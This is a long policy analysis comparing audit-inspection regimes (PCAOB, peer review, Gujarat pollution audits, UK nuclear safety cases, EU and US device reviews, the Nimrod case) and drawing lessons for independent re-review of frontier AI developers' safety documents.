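Inspectors may also compare their findings with those of the firm's internal reviewers on the same audit. Calculating a detection rate for internal review requires this comparison, but the public inspection reports don't give that rate. Publishing a combined figure for the largest firms would let outsiders judge how good internal review is without identifying any client.

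### The latest deficiency rates

The table shows how many inspected audits had Part I.A deficiencies. Most of the counts come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
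| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

These are not estimates of how many audits each firm gets wrong. Suppose a firm does 500 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 30 percent of the risky audits and 5 percent of the other 400 are deficient, the firm's true deficiency rate is 10 percent. But if inspectors pick 48 risky audits and draw 12 at random from all 500, they should expect to find about 16 deficient audits out of 60, or 26 percent.

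A statistician could correct for this if every audit had a known chance of selection, as in the Department of Labor's sample of benefit-plan audits. But PCAOB inspectors use judgement to pick risky audits, so nobody knows those chances. The same problem affects the rate for all inspected firms, which was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024 according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. That rate also depends on which small firms are due for inspection.

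The random selections alone could give a fair estimate, but there are too few of them. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) divides EY's 64 inspected audits into 48 chosen for risk, 12 chosen at random and four chosen by a team that studies particular topics. None of the 12 random audits was deficient, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent. Over three years, at most four of EY's 34 random audits were deficient (12 percent), compared with 43 of all 187 inspected (23 percent).

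The PCAOB says it uses random selection to be unpredictable, and warns against comparing results between firms or years. An earlier PCAOB project on random selection aimed to give a broader picture of audit quality, especially at the Big Four, according to CFO. In August 2026, PCAOB staff suggested inspecting 10 to 25 randomly chosen audits at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus others chosen for risk. The board has not adopted this. Finding six deficient audits in a random sample of 60 would still be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 20 percent, though that range is much narrower than a sample of 12 would give.

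### Did peer reviews carry any information?

The collapse of Enron discredited peer review, but several studies suggest that it was not worthless.

*The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined peer reviews from 1997 to 2003 and found that accounting firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost clients after a critical one. Companies apparently believed that the opinions were informative. This is only indirect evidence that the opinions were right, since companies can also react to a misleading opinion.

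Casterella, Jensen and Knechel had a better test in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, from 2009. They used an insurer's records of malpractice claims that alleged negligent audits by local and regional accounting firms. The number of weaknesses listed in a firm's peer review helped to predict these claims. Claims are an imperfect measure of audit quality because many bad audits never lead to one, but they don't depend on what clients thought of the peer review. The result also suggests that a list of weaknesses is worth publishing even when the firm passes.

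Lennox and Pittman compared the two systems in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) and found that companies did not seem to treat PCAOB reports as useful signals of audit quality. One likely reason is that the PCAOB gives no overall rating and keeps its criticisms of quality controls secret, whereas peer reviewers published both. The public may therefore learn less about a firm from an independent inspector than it did from peer reviewers, even if the inspector knows more.

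DeFond replied the same year, in *How Should the Auditors Be Audited?*, that inspections might still improve audits even if clients learn little from the reports. A firm that fears the PCAOB may work harder whether or not its clients read the report. He also described a trade-off between independence and expertise, since peer reviewers were practising auditors and full-time inspectors were not.

In *Comparing Self-Regulation and Statutory Regulation* (2012), Anantharaman compared peer reviews and PCAOB inspections of the same firms. This comparison came closest to a re-review. The results suggested that some firms had chosen friendly peer reviewers, and that inspectors reported problems the peer reviewers had not.

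That fits the critics' account, but it doesn't show what share of faults the peer reviewers caught. The two groups generally looked at different audits, in different years, and might have disagreed about what counts as serious. A PCAOB inspector who reads a firm's riskiest audits will find more faults than a peer reviewer who reads a broader selection, even if both are equally good. To separate leniency from these other causes, someone would have had to give inspectors a random sample of the files peer reviewers had already read.

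The evidence in favour of peer review also comes mainly from smaller firms, some of which received bad reviews. Critics often noted that no major firm had ever failed a peer review. If every large firm passes, the results can't help anyone choose between them, even if the reviewers are honest. Frontier AI resembles the large-firm case because a handful of companies would review one another.

### KPMG gets hold of the list

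Inspecting a sample of audits shows a firm's ordinary standard of work only if the firm doesn't know in advance which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG found out which of the firm's audits had been selected before the inspections took place.

KPMG had been doing badly in inspections and hired people from the PCAOB. One of them brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and a contact still working there later leaked more. In 2016, KPMG got the list of planned inspections while some of the audit files were still open. Auditors at the time had 45 days after releasing their report to assemble the final file, and KPMG staff used the remaining days to re-review the listed audits and improve the papers.

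The scheme came to light in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had received a tip about an upcoming inspection reported it. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

A leak like this makes the measured deficiency rate too low. Suppose 40 percent of a firm's audits are deficient, and it repairs half of the deficient ones on the list before inspectors arrive. The inspectors will report a rate of 20 percent, while 40 percent of the audits outside the sample are still deficient. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the firm would repair the added files too.

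A programme for AI safety documents should keep its sample secret until the developer and the first reviewer can no longer change anything. Drawing the sample only after the organiser has saved copies of everything would be even safer, because there would be no list to steal before then. Secrecy is harder with a risk-based sample, because people have to discuss which cases look suspicious.

Shortening the time allowed for changes also helps, and in 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that cut it from 45 days to 14. Neither measure deals with staff who leave to work for the companies they used to check, which will happen often in AI because few people have the right skills. A re-review programme could at least keep staff who are negotiating for a job at a developer from seeing any information about that developer's documents.

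### Attempts to abolish and shrink the PCAOB

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies and stockbrokers, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of audit firms. It still depends on politicians, because the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC then replaced all but one board member. It approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52 percent. SEC (2026) described the cuts as "fiscal discipline". The PCAOB has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget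 for 2027*).

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that audits improved so much in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. He suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some of the inspectors' findings before publication.

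Kramer's main clue is that the 2026 reports came out on different dates. Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, while all four had carried the same February date the year before. EY improved the most, and both the new PCAOB chair and the SEC's chief accountant used to work there. Kramer does not know whether they took part in decisions about EY, and he admits that his explanation is speculative.

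Several facts suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. The rate had already fallen in 2024, under the old board. The PCAOB's acting chair reported better preliminary results for 2025 before the new chair took office in February 2026. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, though they have less political influence than the Big Four. The 8 percent rate is also less surprising given that the Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, though it would be unlikely to attribute it to a lenient regulator.

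However, the SEC can change inspection findings, and in 2026 the PCAOB updated one published report because of an SEC decision (PCAOB, 2026). By law, draft reports and firms' objections are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the SEC also changed findings about the Big Four before publication. METR avoided this problem by publishing both its first and final reviews of Anthropic's report. If Congress changed the law, the PCAOB could do something similar by publishing the number of serious findings in each draft.

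Future rates may be even harder to compare with past ones. The staff ideas from August would replace Parts I.A to I.C with a new severity scale, and some findings that now count as Part I.A deficiencies would rank below an "audit failure". The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality-control systems and use individual audits mainly to confirm how those systems work, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Medicare made a similar shift from results to process when it gave up repeat inspections, but the PCAOB would still read some audit files.

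Meanwhile, large firms will face less outside checking of those quality-control systems. The PCAOB's 2024 standard would have required them to have an outside expert evaluate the systems. In June 2026, the new board proposed dropping this requirement (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and it did so in September. George Botic, the only member left from the old board, objected, according to Accounting Today.

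## The Gujarat experiment: auditors the inspected firm neither chooses nor pays

US accounting firms and hospitals choose and pay their own reviewers, but checks on those reviewers don't show how much harm the payment does. A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, comes closer to showing this. When factories hired their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported 85 percent of readings as within legal limits, but independent re-tests found that only 56 percent were. When researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-tested some of their work, the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to 5.

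### Audits for less than they cost

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

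An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. Plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it gave them only a cursory look.

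### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
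3. Staff from engineering colleges re-tested a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

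The colleges were well suited to this work because they had plenty of experience auditing the state's most polluting plants, and the rules kept them from competing to audit the smaller plants in the trial.

Near the end of 2010, the colleges also re-tested plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay. This let the researchers measure false reporting under both systems.

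The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-tests, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and expected that some wouldn't work on their own. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-tests could keep the extra money without changing anything. With re-tests but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients.

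The bonus for accuracy started a year later, at the start of 2010, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began, compared with the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have had the same effect.

### How re-testing exposed the false reports

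The clearest example is dust from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, and 73 percent of the readings were between 75 and 100 percent of it.

The audit reports alone couldn't prove anyone was lying. Plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most of them could barely meet. In either case, the re-tests would also have clustered just below the limit. Instead, the re-tests found only 19 percent of plants there and 59 percent above the limit.

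The re-tests also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who never took a sample still had to write down a number, and a number just under the limit was unlikely to attract attention. The false reports therefore hid some of the cleanest plants as well as some of the dirtiest.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
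| Dust readings just below the limit, according to re-tests | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to re-tests | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between auditors and re-tests, all readings | 29 points | 5 points |

These figures also give an upper bound on the auditors' detection rate. Under the old system, re-tests found about 443 of every 1,000 readings over the limit, but auditors reported only 155, so they caught at most 35 percent of the violations. Under the new system, re-tests found about 385 and auditors reported 331, so they caught at most 86 percent. The true rates could be lower, because auditors and re-testers might have found violations at different plants.

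Some of the 29-point gap may reflect real differences in pollution, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their cleaning equipment for the day. But plants under both systems had this warning, so it can't explain why the new system did so much better. The re-tests of the old system also drew disproportionately on plants whose auditors worked under both systems, so the gap across all plants may have been somewhat different.

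The improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors either. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A firm could have sent its more careful staff to the plants in the new system, but the simplest explanation is that the same firms reported more honestly when they no longer risked losing clients for it.

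### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30.

Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator closed plants or cut off their electricity mainly when they were many times over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little reason to clean up.

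*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, describes the result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. That wording overstates the result, because the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The overall estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it by almost half, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

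Around 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. Re-testing audited plants can't reveal this, just as re-reading peer reviews did not identify the accounting firms that had never enrolled.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-testers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The old system also left a lot of room for improvement, so a similar reform might achieve less where reviewers already do most of their work honestly.

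### Factory inspectors and Italian town auditors

Evidence from global supply chains also suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. Big brands often require audits of their suppliers' working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

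These counts are weaker evidence than Gujarat's re-tests. A supplier that pays for its own audit may run a better factory, and one that sees the same team again may have fixed the problems from last time. An auditor's training is less likely to depend on how good the factory is, so differences between factories are less likely to explain the training result. That result also suggests that changing who pays won't help much if the reviewers lack skill.

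Italy tried random assignment without the other parts of the Gujarat package. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term expired. The share of auditors who served a second term in the same town fell from 57 percent to about 1 percent.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns' budget surpluses then rose by 8 percent, mainly because the towns collected more property tax. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that reported surpluses fell. Vannutelli and Barone's team both consider their results a success. Vannutelli thinks independent auditors made towns manage their money better, while Barone's team thinks the auditors made towns report their finances more honestly.

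Differences in method may explain the conflict. For example, Barone and colleagues compared reformed towns partly with towns in two self-governing regions, which Vannutelli left out because they set their own budget rules. Neither paper had independent auditors recheck the same accounts, which could have shown whether the old reports were false. Barone and colleagues instead looked for unnatural patterns in the digits of the published figures. They found no change in Italy as a whole, but fewer such patterns in the centre and south after the reform.

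### What India adopted

Gujarat made the reform permanent in 2015. It now uses software to assign auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, says that academic experts also recheck the auditors' work. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL lists paying auditors for accuracy among the parts that Gujarat adopted, and neither gives a rate of false reporting since 2015. The reform may still be working well, but the published success figures come from the trial.

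The national government followed with its Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment but leaves the fees and method of payment to later guidelines. Another clause lets auditors accept work "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company being audited, which could bring back the old conflict of interest. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* also calls for pooled fees and re-audits.

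If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this undermines the auditors, and that nobody has to publish the audit reports. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether an official had corrected a bad audit or overruled a good one.

Italy partly reversed its reform in 2019, when large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

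### From chimneys to safety arguments

The amount of dust leaving a chimney has a true value. It changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and re-tester will sometimes disagree, but these differences should largely cancel out over hundreds of readings. Whether a safety argument is sound is partly a matter of judgement, and disagreements between reviewers may not cancel out. If every re-reviewer trained as a safety engineer, for example, they might all give too much weight to the same kinds of objection.

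Some parts of a safety document can be tested again, much as a chimney's emissions can be measured again. A first reviewer might repeat a developer's tests, and someone else could then repeat a random fifth of them. But a single re-test catches only large errors. If a model succeeds in 21 of 50 attempts (42 percent), an honest repeat with another 50 could easily give anything from about 23 to 61 percent. Re-testers could also look for results that cluster just below a developer's danger threshold, but they would need many results, and the developer might have chosen the threshold after seeing them.

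Paying first reviewers for accuracy would be risky for the parts of a review that depend on judgement, because it would reward them for agreeing with the re-reviewer. A first reviewer who spotted an unusual but important objection might leave it out for fear that the re-reviewer would call it a false alarm. A bonus for detection rate alone would instead encourage them to list every objection the re-reviewer might raise.

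The scores would also be unreliable. Suppose one reviewer catches half of all serious faults and another catches 30 percent. If the re-review of a document finds 10 serious faults, the weaker reviewer would score at least as well as the better one about 24 percent of the time. Gujarat could average each auditor's score over many readings, but an AI safety reviewer might handle only one or two documents a year.

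Random assignment and a flat fee are easier to transfer to AI safety reviews because they reduce the motive for leniency and don't require anyone to score the reviewer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator choose AI auditors or that a central fund pay them. Gujarat's results support doing both alongside re-checks, but they don't show that either would be enough alone.

A regulator could test whether payment affects judgement even without knowing which arguments are sound. It would give each document to two reviewers, one chosen and paid by the developer and one assigned by the regulator at a flat fee. A re-reviewer who didn't know which was which would then check both reviews. The re-reviewer's mistakes should affect the two groups about equally, so a consistent difference in how often each group detects flaws would suggest that the way reviewers are chosen and paid affects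 their judgement.

The difficulty is finding enough documents. Suppose assigned reviewers catch 50 percent of serious faults and hired ones catch 30 percent, with 12 faults per document and the same modest correlation between them as before (*ρ* = 0.2). The regulator would need about 25 documents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Five developers on Anthropic's schedule would take about 15 months to two and a half years to publish that many.

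## Regulators that read samples of safety files: nuclear plants and medical devices

Nuclear operators and medical-device makers must argue in writing that their plants and devices are safe, so checks on the reviewers of those arguments are a closer parallel to re-reviewing AI safety documents than checks on pollution readings. British nuclear inspectors read parts of safety cases that the operator's own reviewers have already approved. European and US authorities re-review device files that private reviewers have assessed. These checks can expose a bad first review, but the rules governing them do not require anyone to publish a detection rate.

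### Reviews inside the nuclear operator

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses British nuclear sites and expects operators to review their own safety cases before it reads them. ONR's *LC 14*, an inspection guide, describes up to three stages:

1. Peer reviewers check that the authors identified the hazards properly and used accepted methods.
2. For more significant cases, people independent of both the authors and the plant's operations may carry out an independent nuclear safety assessment.
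3. A nuclear safety committee then considers the more significant cases. At least one member who is independent of the operator's operations must attend each meeting.

The amount of review depends on how much harm the activity could do if its authors planned it badly, not on the risk they calculated. Otherwise, authors who underestimated a risk would get a lighter review, which would be less likely to catch the mistake. For the same reason, a frontier AI developer shouldn't get a lighter review for estimating a very low risk in its own safety document.

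ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) defines an independent challenger as someone who has no management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no part in developing the plan. Challengers should have direct access to the board and be able to advise managers to stop work. If managers reject a formal letter of concern, they should record why. A re-reviewer could use that record to tell whether the challengers missed a fault or managers overruled them.

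These rules separate challengers from the people whose work they check, but the operator still pays for the challenge. ONR also expects someone independent to review the internal challenge from time to time, and encourages operators to invite other nuclear companies to do so, which would be a form of industry peer review.

### How inspectors choose what to read

ONR inspectors seldom read a whole safety case. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells them to work out what a good case should contain before they read much of the operator's version. This helps them notice omissions, which are often the most serious faults. Barrett and colleagues recommended the same order after reviewing DeepMind's safety case.

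The inspector then reads the main claims and arguments and chooses a risk-based sample of parts to examine closely. Most of these parts concern serious hazards, new technology or large uncertainties, but some may come from less important areas. The inspector should record the reasons for the choice.

Dallas particularly recommends taking a "deep thin slice", or examining a narrow topic in great detail. Suppose an operator claims that a cooling pump would still work after an earthquake. An inspector might trace that claim from the summary to the engineering calculation and the test data behind it, then inspect the installed pump to see whether it matches the one in the calculation. For an AI safety document, a reviewer could trace the claim that a model fails a dangerous task to the records of individual attempts, and check that the developer tested the same model it deployed.

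When time is short, inspectors should take fewer samples but examine each one just as thoroughly. Dallas considers three or four samples enough for most inspections that compare a plant with its paperwork. The inspector should normally choose the samples, because the operator might offer its best work. If a sample reveals a weakness, the inspector takes more samples but checks them only for that weakness.

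A sample of four items can expose a common fault but easily miss a rare one. If the items are picked at random, the sample will miss a fault 6 percent of the time when it affects half the items in the file, and 66 percent of the time when it affects one in ten. Inspectors who choose items well should miss fewer faults than a random sample would.

ONR's *Risk-informed and targeted engagements (RITE)* (2024) acknowledges that sampling may leave some shortfalls undiscovered. If an inspector had good reasons for choosing the sample and found good compliance, ONR sees no need to keep looking. This is a reasonable use of a regulator's time, since the operator remains legally responsible for safety. But a programme to measure how often internal reviewers miss faults would also need a random sample.

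Inspectors should also be wary of spoken assurances. They may accept one if, for example, the safety case would be sound without it, and they should record who gave it. If the assurance concerns a point central to the safety case, the operator must supply evidence, even if that means repeating the original work. Anthropic's first answer to METR about how it had trained Opus 4 was mistaken, which shows why this caution is useful.

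### When the internal review was weak

ONR inspectors rate formal safety submissions green, amber or red. A green submission has at most minor shortfalls, an amber one has significant shortfalls, and a red one has major inadequacies that need prompt action.

The rating applies to the version that the operator's own reviewers approved. Correcting a serious fault after an inspector finds it doesn't improve the rating. Inspectors don't rate early drafts, so an operator can ask for advice on them without harming its record. AI developers could do the same by sharing drafts freely and then freezing the version that their internal reviewers approve.

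ONR may withhold permission for work that depends on an amber submission, and should withhold it for a red one. If a red submission was meant to justify keeping a plant running, Dallas's guidance calls for an order to shut down the plant or process concerned.

If a case needed significant changes before ONR could approve it, inspectors should look for the failing in the operator's internal process. Past shortcomings also affect how closely they inspect that process in future. ONR suggests that inspectors talk to authors, independent reviewers and committee members, and ask what happened to the reviewers' findings.

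By contrast, ONR says that greater confidence in an operator's internal review and challenge lets it direct its own effort elsewhere. This rewards good reviewers, but ONR may then take longer to notice if their work gets worse. Re-reviewing a few randomly chosen submissions from every operator, including the trusted ones, would reduce that risk.

ONR's inspectors can make mistakes too. Colleagues peer-review their reports, and ONR has a procedure for resolving professional disagreements. Dallas also warns inspectors not to let an operator's deadline make their work less thorough. AI reviewers will probably face similar pressure, since a developer might want a review finished before a product launch.

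### What ONR publishes about the results

The closest thing to a score that ONR publishes is each site's attention level, which can be routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. Its *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels* lists 17 indicators that inspectors consider for nuclear safety. One is the adequacy of the safety case and another is internal assurance and challenge. The rest include accidents and other incidents, enforcement action and the management of radioactive waste.

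An attention level is therefore a poor measure of how well a site's internal reviewers work. A site may need extra attention because it contains more dangerous material, even if its reviewers are excellent, and weak reviewers alone may not move a site above the routine level.

Inspectors may rate an indicator as routine if they have collected no evidence on it during the year, so a routine rating doesn't show whether ONR looked and was satisfied or didn't look at all. A director reviews every proposed level above routine but only a sample, if any, of the routine ones, so ONR is less likely to recheck a rating that is too lenient than one that is too strict.

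ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s annual report on Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025) reports that most inspections confirmed good compliance, though the regulator's inspectors do not choose at random where to look.

The same report says that ONR asked 14 nuclear companies to assess how well their 32 sites could cope with climate change, then carried out five site inspections between June and October 2024. ONR found no fundamental problem with current safety, but thought the companies needed to do more for the medium and long term. It chose the sites partly from the companies' answers. Comparing those answers with the inspectors' findings would give a limited measure of how reliable the self-assessments were.

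ONR sometimes criticises a particular review in public. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) reported that in October 2026 ONR said the periodic safety review at the Sizewell B power station needed improvement. In a periodic safety review, the operator systematically re-examines the plant and its own safety case, normally at least every ten years. The review can catch problems that have developed since the original case, such as ageing equipment or outdated standards. One criticised review doesn't show how often such reviews are weak.

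ONR could calculate a detection rate for operators' internal reviewers from records its rules already require. For each amber or red submission, it would check whether those reviewers had raised the serious faults ONR found. Publishing one combined figure for all sites would not expose confidential details of any plant. The figure would cover only the parts ONR chose to read.

### Europe re-reviews the reviewers of medical devices

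European rules for medical devices require this kind of check. A manufacturer that wants to sell a higher-risk device, such as a heart valve, writes a technical file with evidence that the device is safe and effective. A notified body, usually a private firm approved by a national authority, assesses the file and issues a certificate. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as a US hospital chooses and pays its accreditor.

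Article 45 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires the national authority to review "an appropriate number" of the assessments made by each notified body, the organization that first reviews a device. The authority must examine the notified body's procedure and conclusions, and read the manufacturer's documents that the notified body relied on.

The regulation sets no minimum number or percentage of files to sample. The authority must write a plan for a sample that represents the types and risks of the devices the notified body certifies, especially high-risk ones. A group of experts from the EU's member states can ask to see the plan and recommend a larger or smaller sample.

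This flexibility makes sense because a file for a simple device takes much less work to review than one for a new implant. But an authority with few specialists could choose a very small sample and call it appropriate. Sampling more files for high-risk devices would also distort the overall miss rate, unless the authority weighted its results as the US Department of Labor did for benefit-plan audits.

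Some files never get a first review, because for many medium-risk devices the notified body assesses only representative examples from each category or group. Article 45 covers the notified body's assessments, so the authority's sample would not include a bad file that the notified body never opened.

Each country must report its monitoring of notified bodies to the European Commission every year. The full report is confidential, but the public gets a summary. The regulation does not require the summary to give the share of serious faults that notified bodies missed, so manufacturers and patients can't rely on it to compare those bodies.

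The national authority has its own conflict of interest, because it approved the notified body. A re-review that found serious faults might suggest that the authority had chosen badly or supervised poorly. Periodic reassessments by teams that include experts from other countries and the Commission reduce this problem. An AI regulator that licensed private reviewers would have the same conflict, and could also bring in outsiders for some of its re-reviews.

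The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while its paperwork described an approved gel, and it hid this from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland. French authorities stopped sales in 2010. Even a careful re-reading of the paperwork would not have exposed the fraud. An inspector would have had to visit unannounced or test the implants. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The equivalent for AI would be to test the model that customers use, in case it differs from the one described in the safety document.

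### The US regulator used to read every file again

Under a 1997 law, makers of some low- and medium-risk medical devices can pay an accredited private reviewer to assess their application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The reviewer judges whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision.

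For years the FDA routinely re-reviewed these applications. This avoided the sampling problem and could catch a mistake before the device went on sale. But it duplicated the work, so manufacturers had less reason to pay a private reviewer. FDA staff could also see the private reviewer's recommendation, so the re-reviews were not blind.

In a 2017 fee agreement with industry, the FDA agreed to end routine re-review. It planned instead to train and audit the private reviewers, and to publish performance figures for any that had completed at least five applications. These figures could include, for example, the share of devices found not to be equivalent, the average number of times the FDA put an application on hold, and the average time to a positive decision.

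The number of holds is probably the most useful of these measures, since the FDA often pauses an application because information is missing that the private reviewer could have obtained. It is not a detection rate, however, because a hold may concern a trivial point and the count leaves out faults that both the private reviewer and the FDA missed. Speed is a worse guide to quality, because a lenient reviewer can also be fast.

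Five applications are also a small sample. If a reviewer completes five without a hold, its true hold rate could still be as high as 45 percent. An AI safety reviewer might take several years to complete five reviews, so early rankings of reviewers would mostly reflect luck.

The FDA's original approach may suit AI better than it suited medical devices. Developers publish so few risk reports that a regulator could read all of them and re-review a random sample in more depth. The regulator would also avoid arguments about which developers it had picked.

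### How an adviser endorsed the Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case meant to address such dangers, and an independent adviser had endorsed it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review of the disaster, published his findings in 2009. BAE Systems, a defence company, had compiled most of the safety case under a contract with the ministry's Nimrod team. Its staff inspected aircraft to identify hazards, then assessed those hazards largely from documents. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork.

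BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open", or unresolved, and about 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was finished and did not disclose how much remained.

The ministry's team was paying QinetiQ, another defence company, for independent advice. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, did not read BAE Systems' reports, and later endorsed the work. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully either, and had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The team later classed the duct hazard as tolerable.

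QinetiQ, which reviewed the Nimrod safety case, was not paid by BAE Systems, which wrote it. But QinetiQ's client also wanted the project finished, and an objection would have delayed it. This may have made QinetiQ less inclined to object, though carelessness and confusion about its role would be enough to explain what happened.

Haddon-Cave also listed common faults of bad safety cases, and ONR's *Safety cases* reproduces the list as a warning to nuclear inspectors. Companies often hired consultants who had little practical knowledge of the equipment, and the people who used and maintained it had too little say. Operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not know that the original safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Auditors tended to check how a company had produced its case and pay little attention to whether the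 argument was right.

### What a sampled re-review would have caught

A re-review of the Nimrod safety case would have caught some of these failures easily and others only by luck.

| Failure | Would a re-review have caught it? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left about 40 percent of hazards open | Almost certainly. Four randomly chosen hazards would include an open one about 87 percent of the time, and a simple count would show the scale. |
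| QinetiQ endorsed reports it had not read | Probably, if the re-reviewer asked for its working notes and found no sign of a real check. |
| BAE Systems did not properly assess the fire hazard from the duct | Only by luck in a small random sample. Concentrating on hazards that could destroy the aircraft would improve the odds. |
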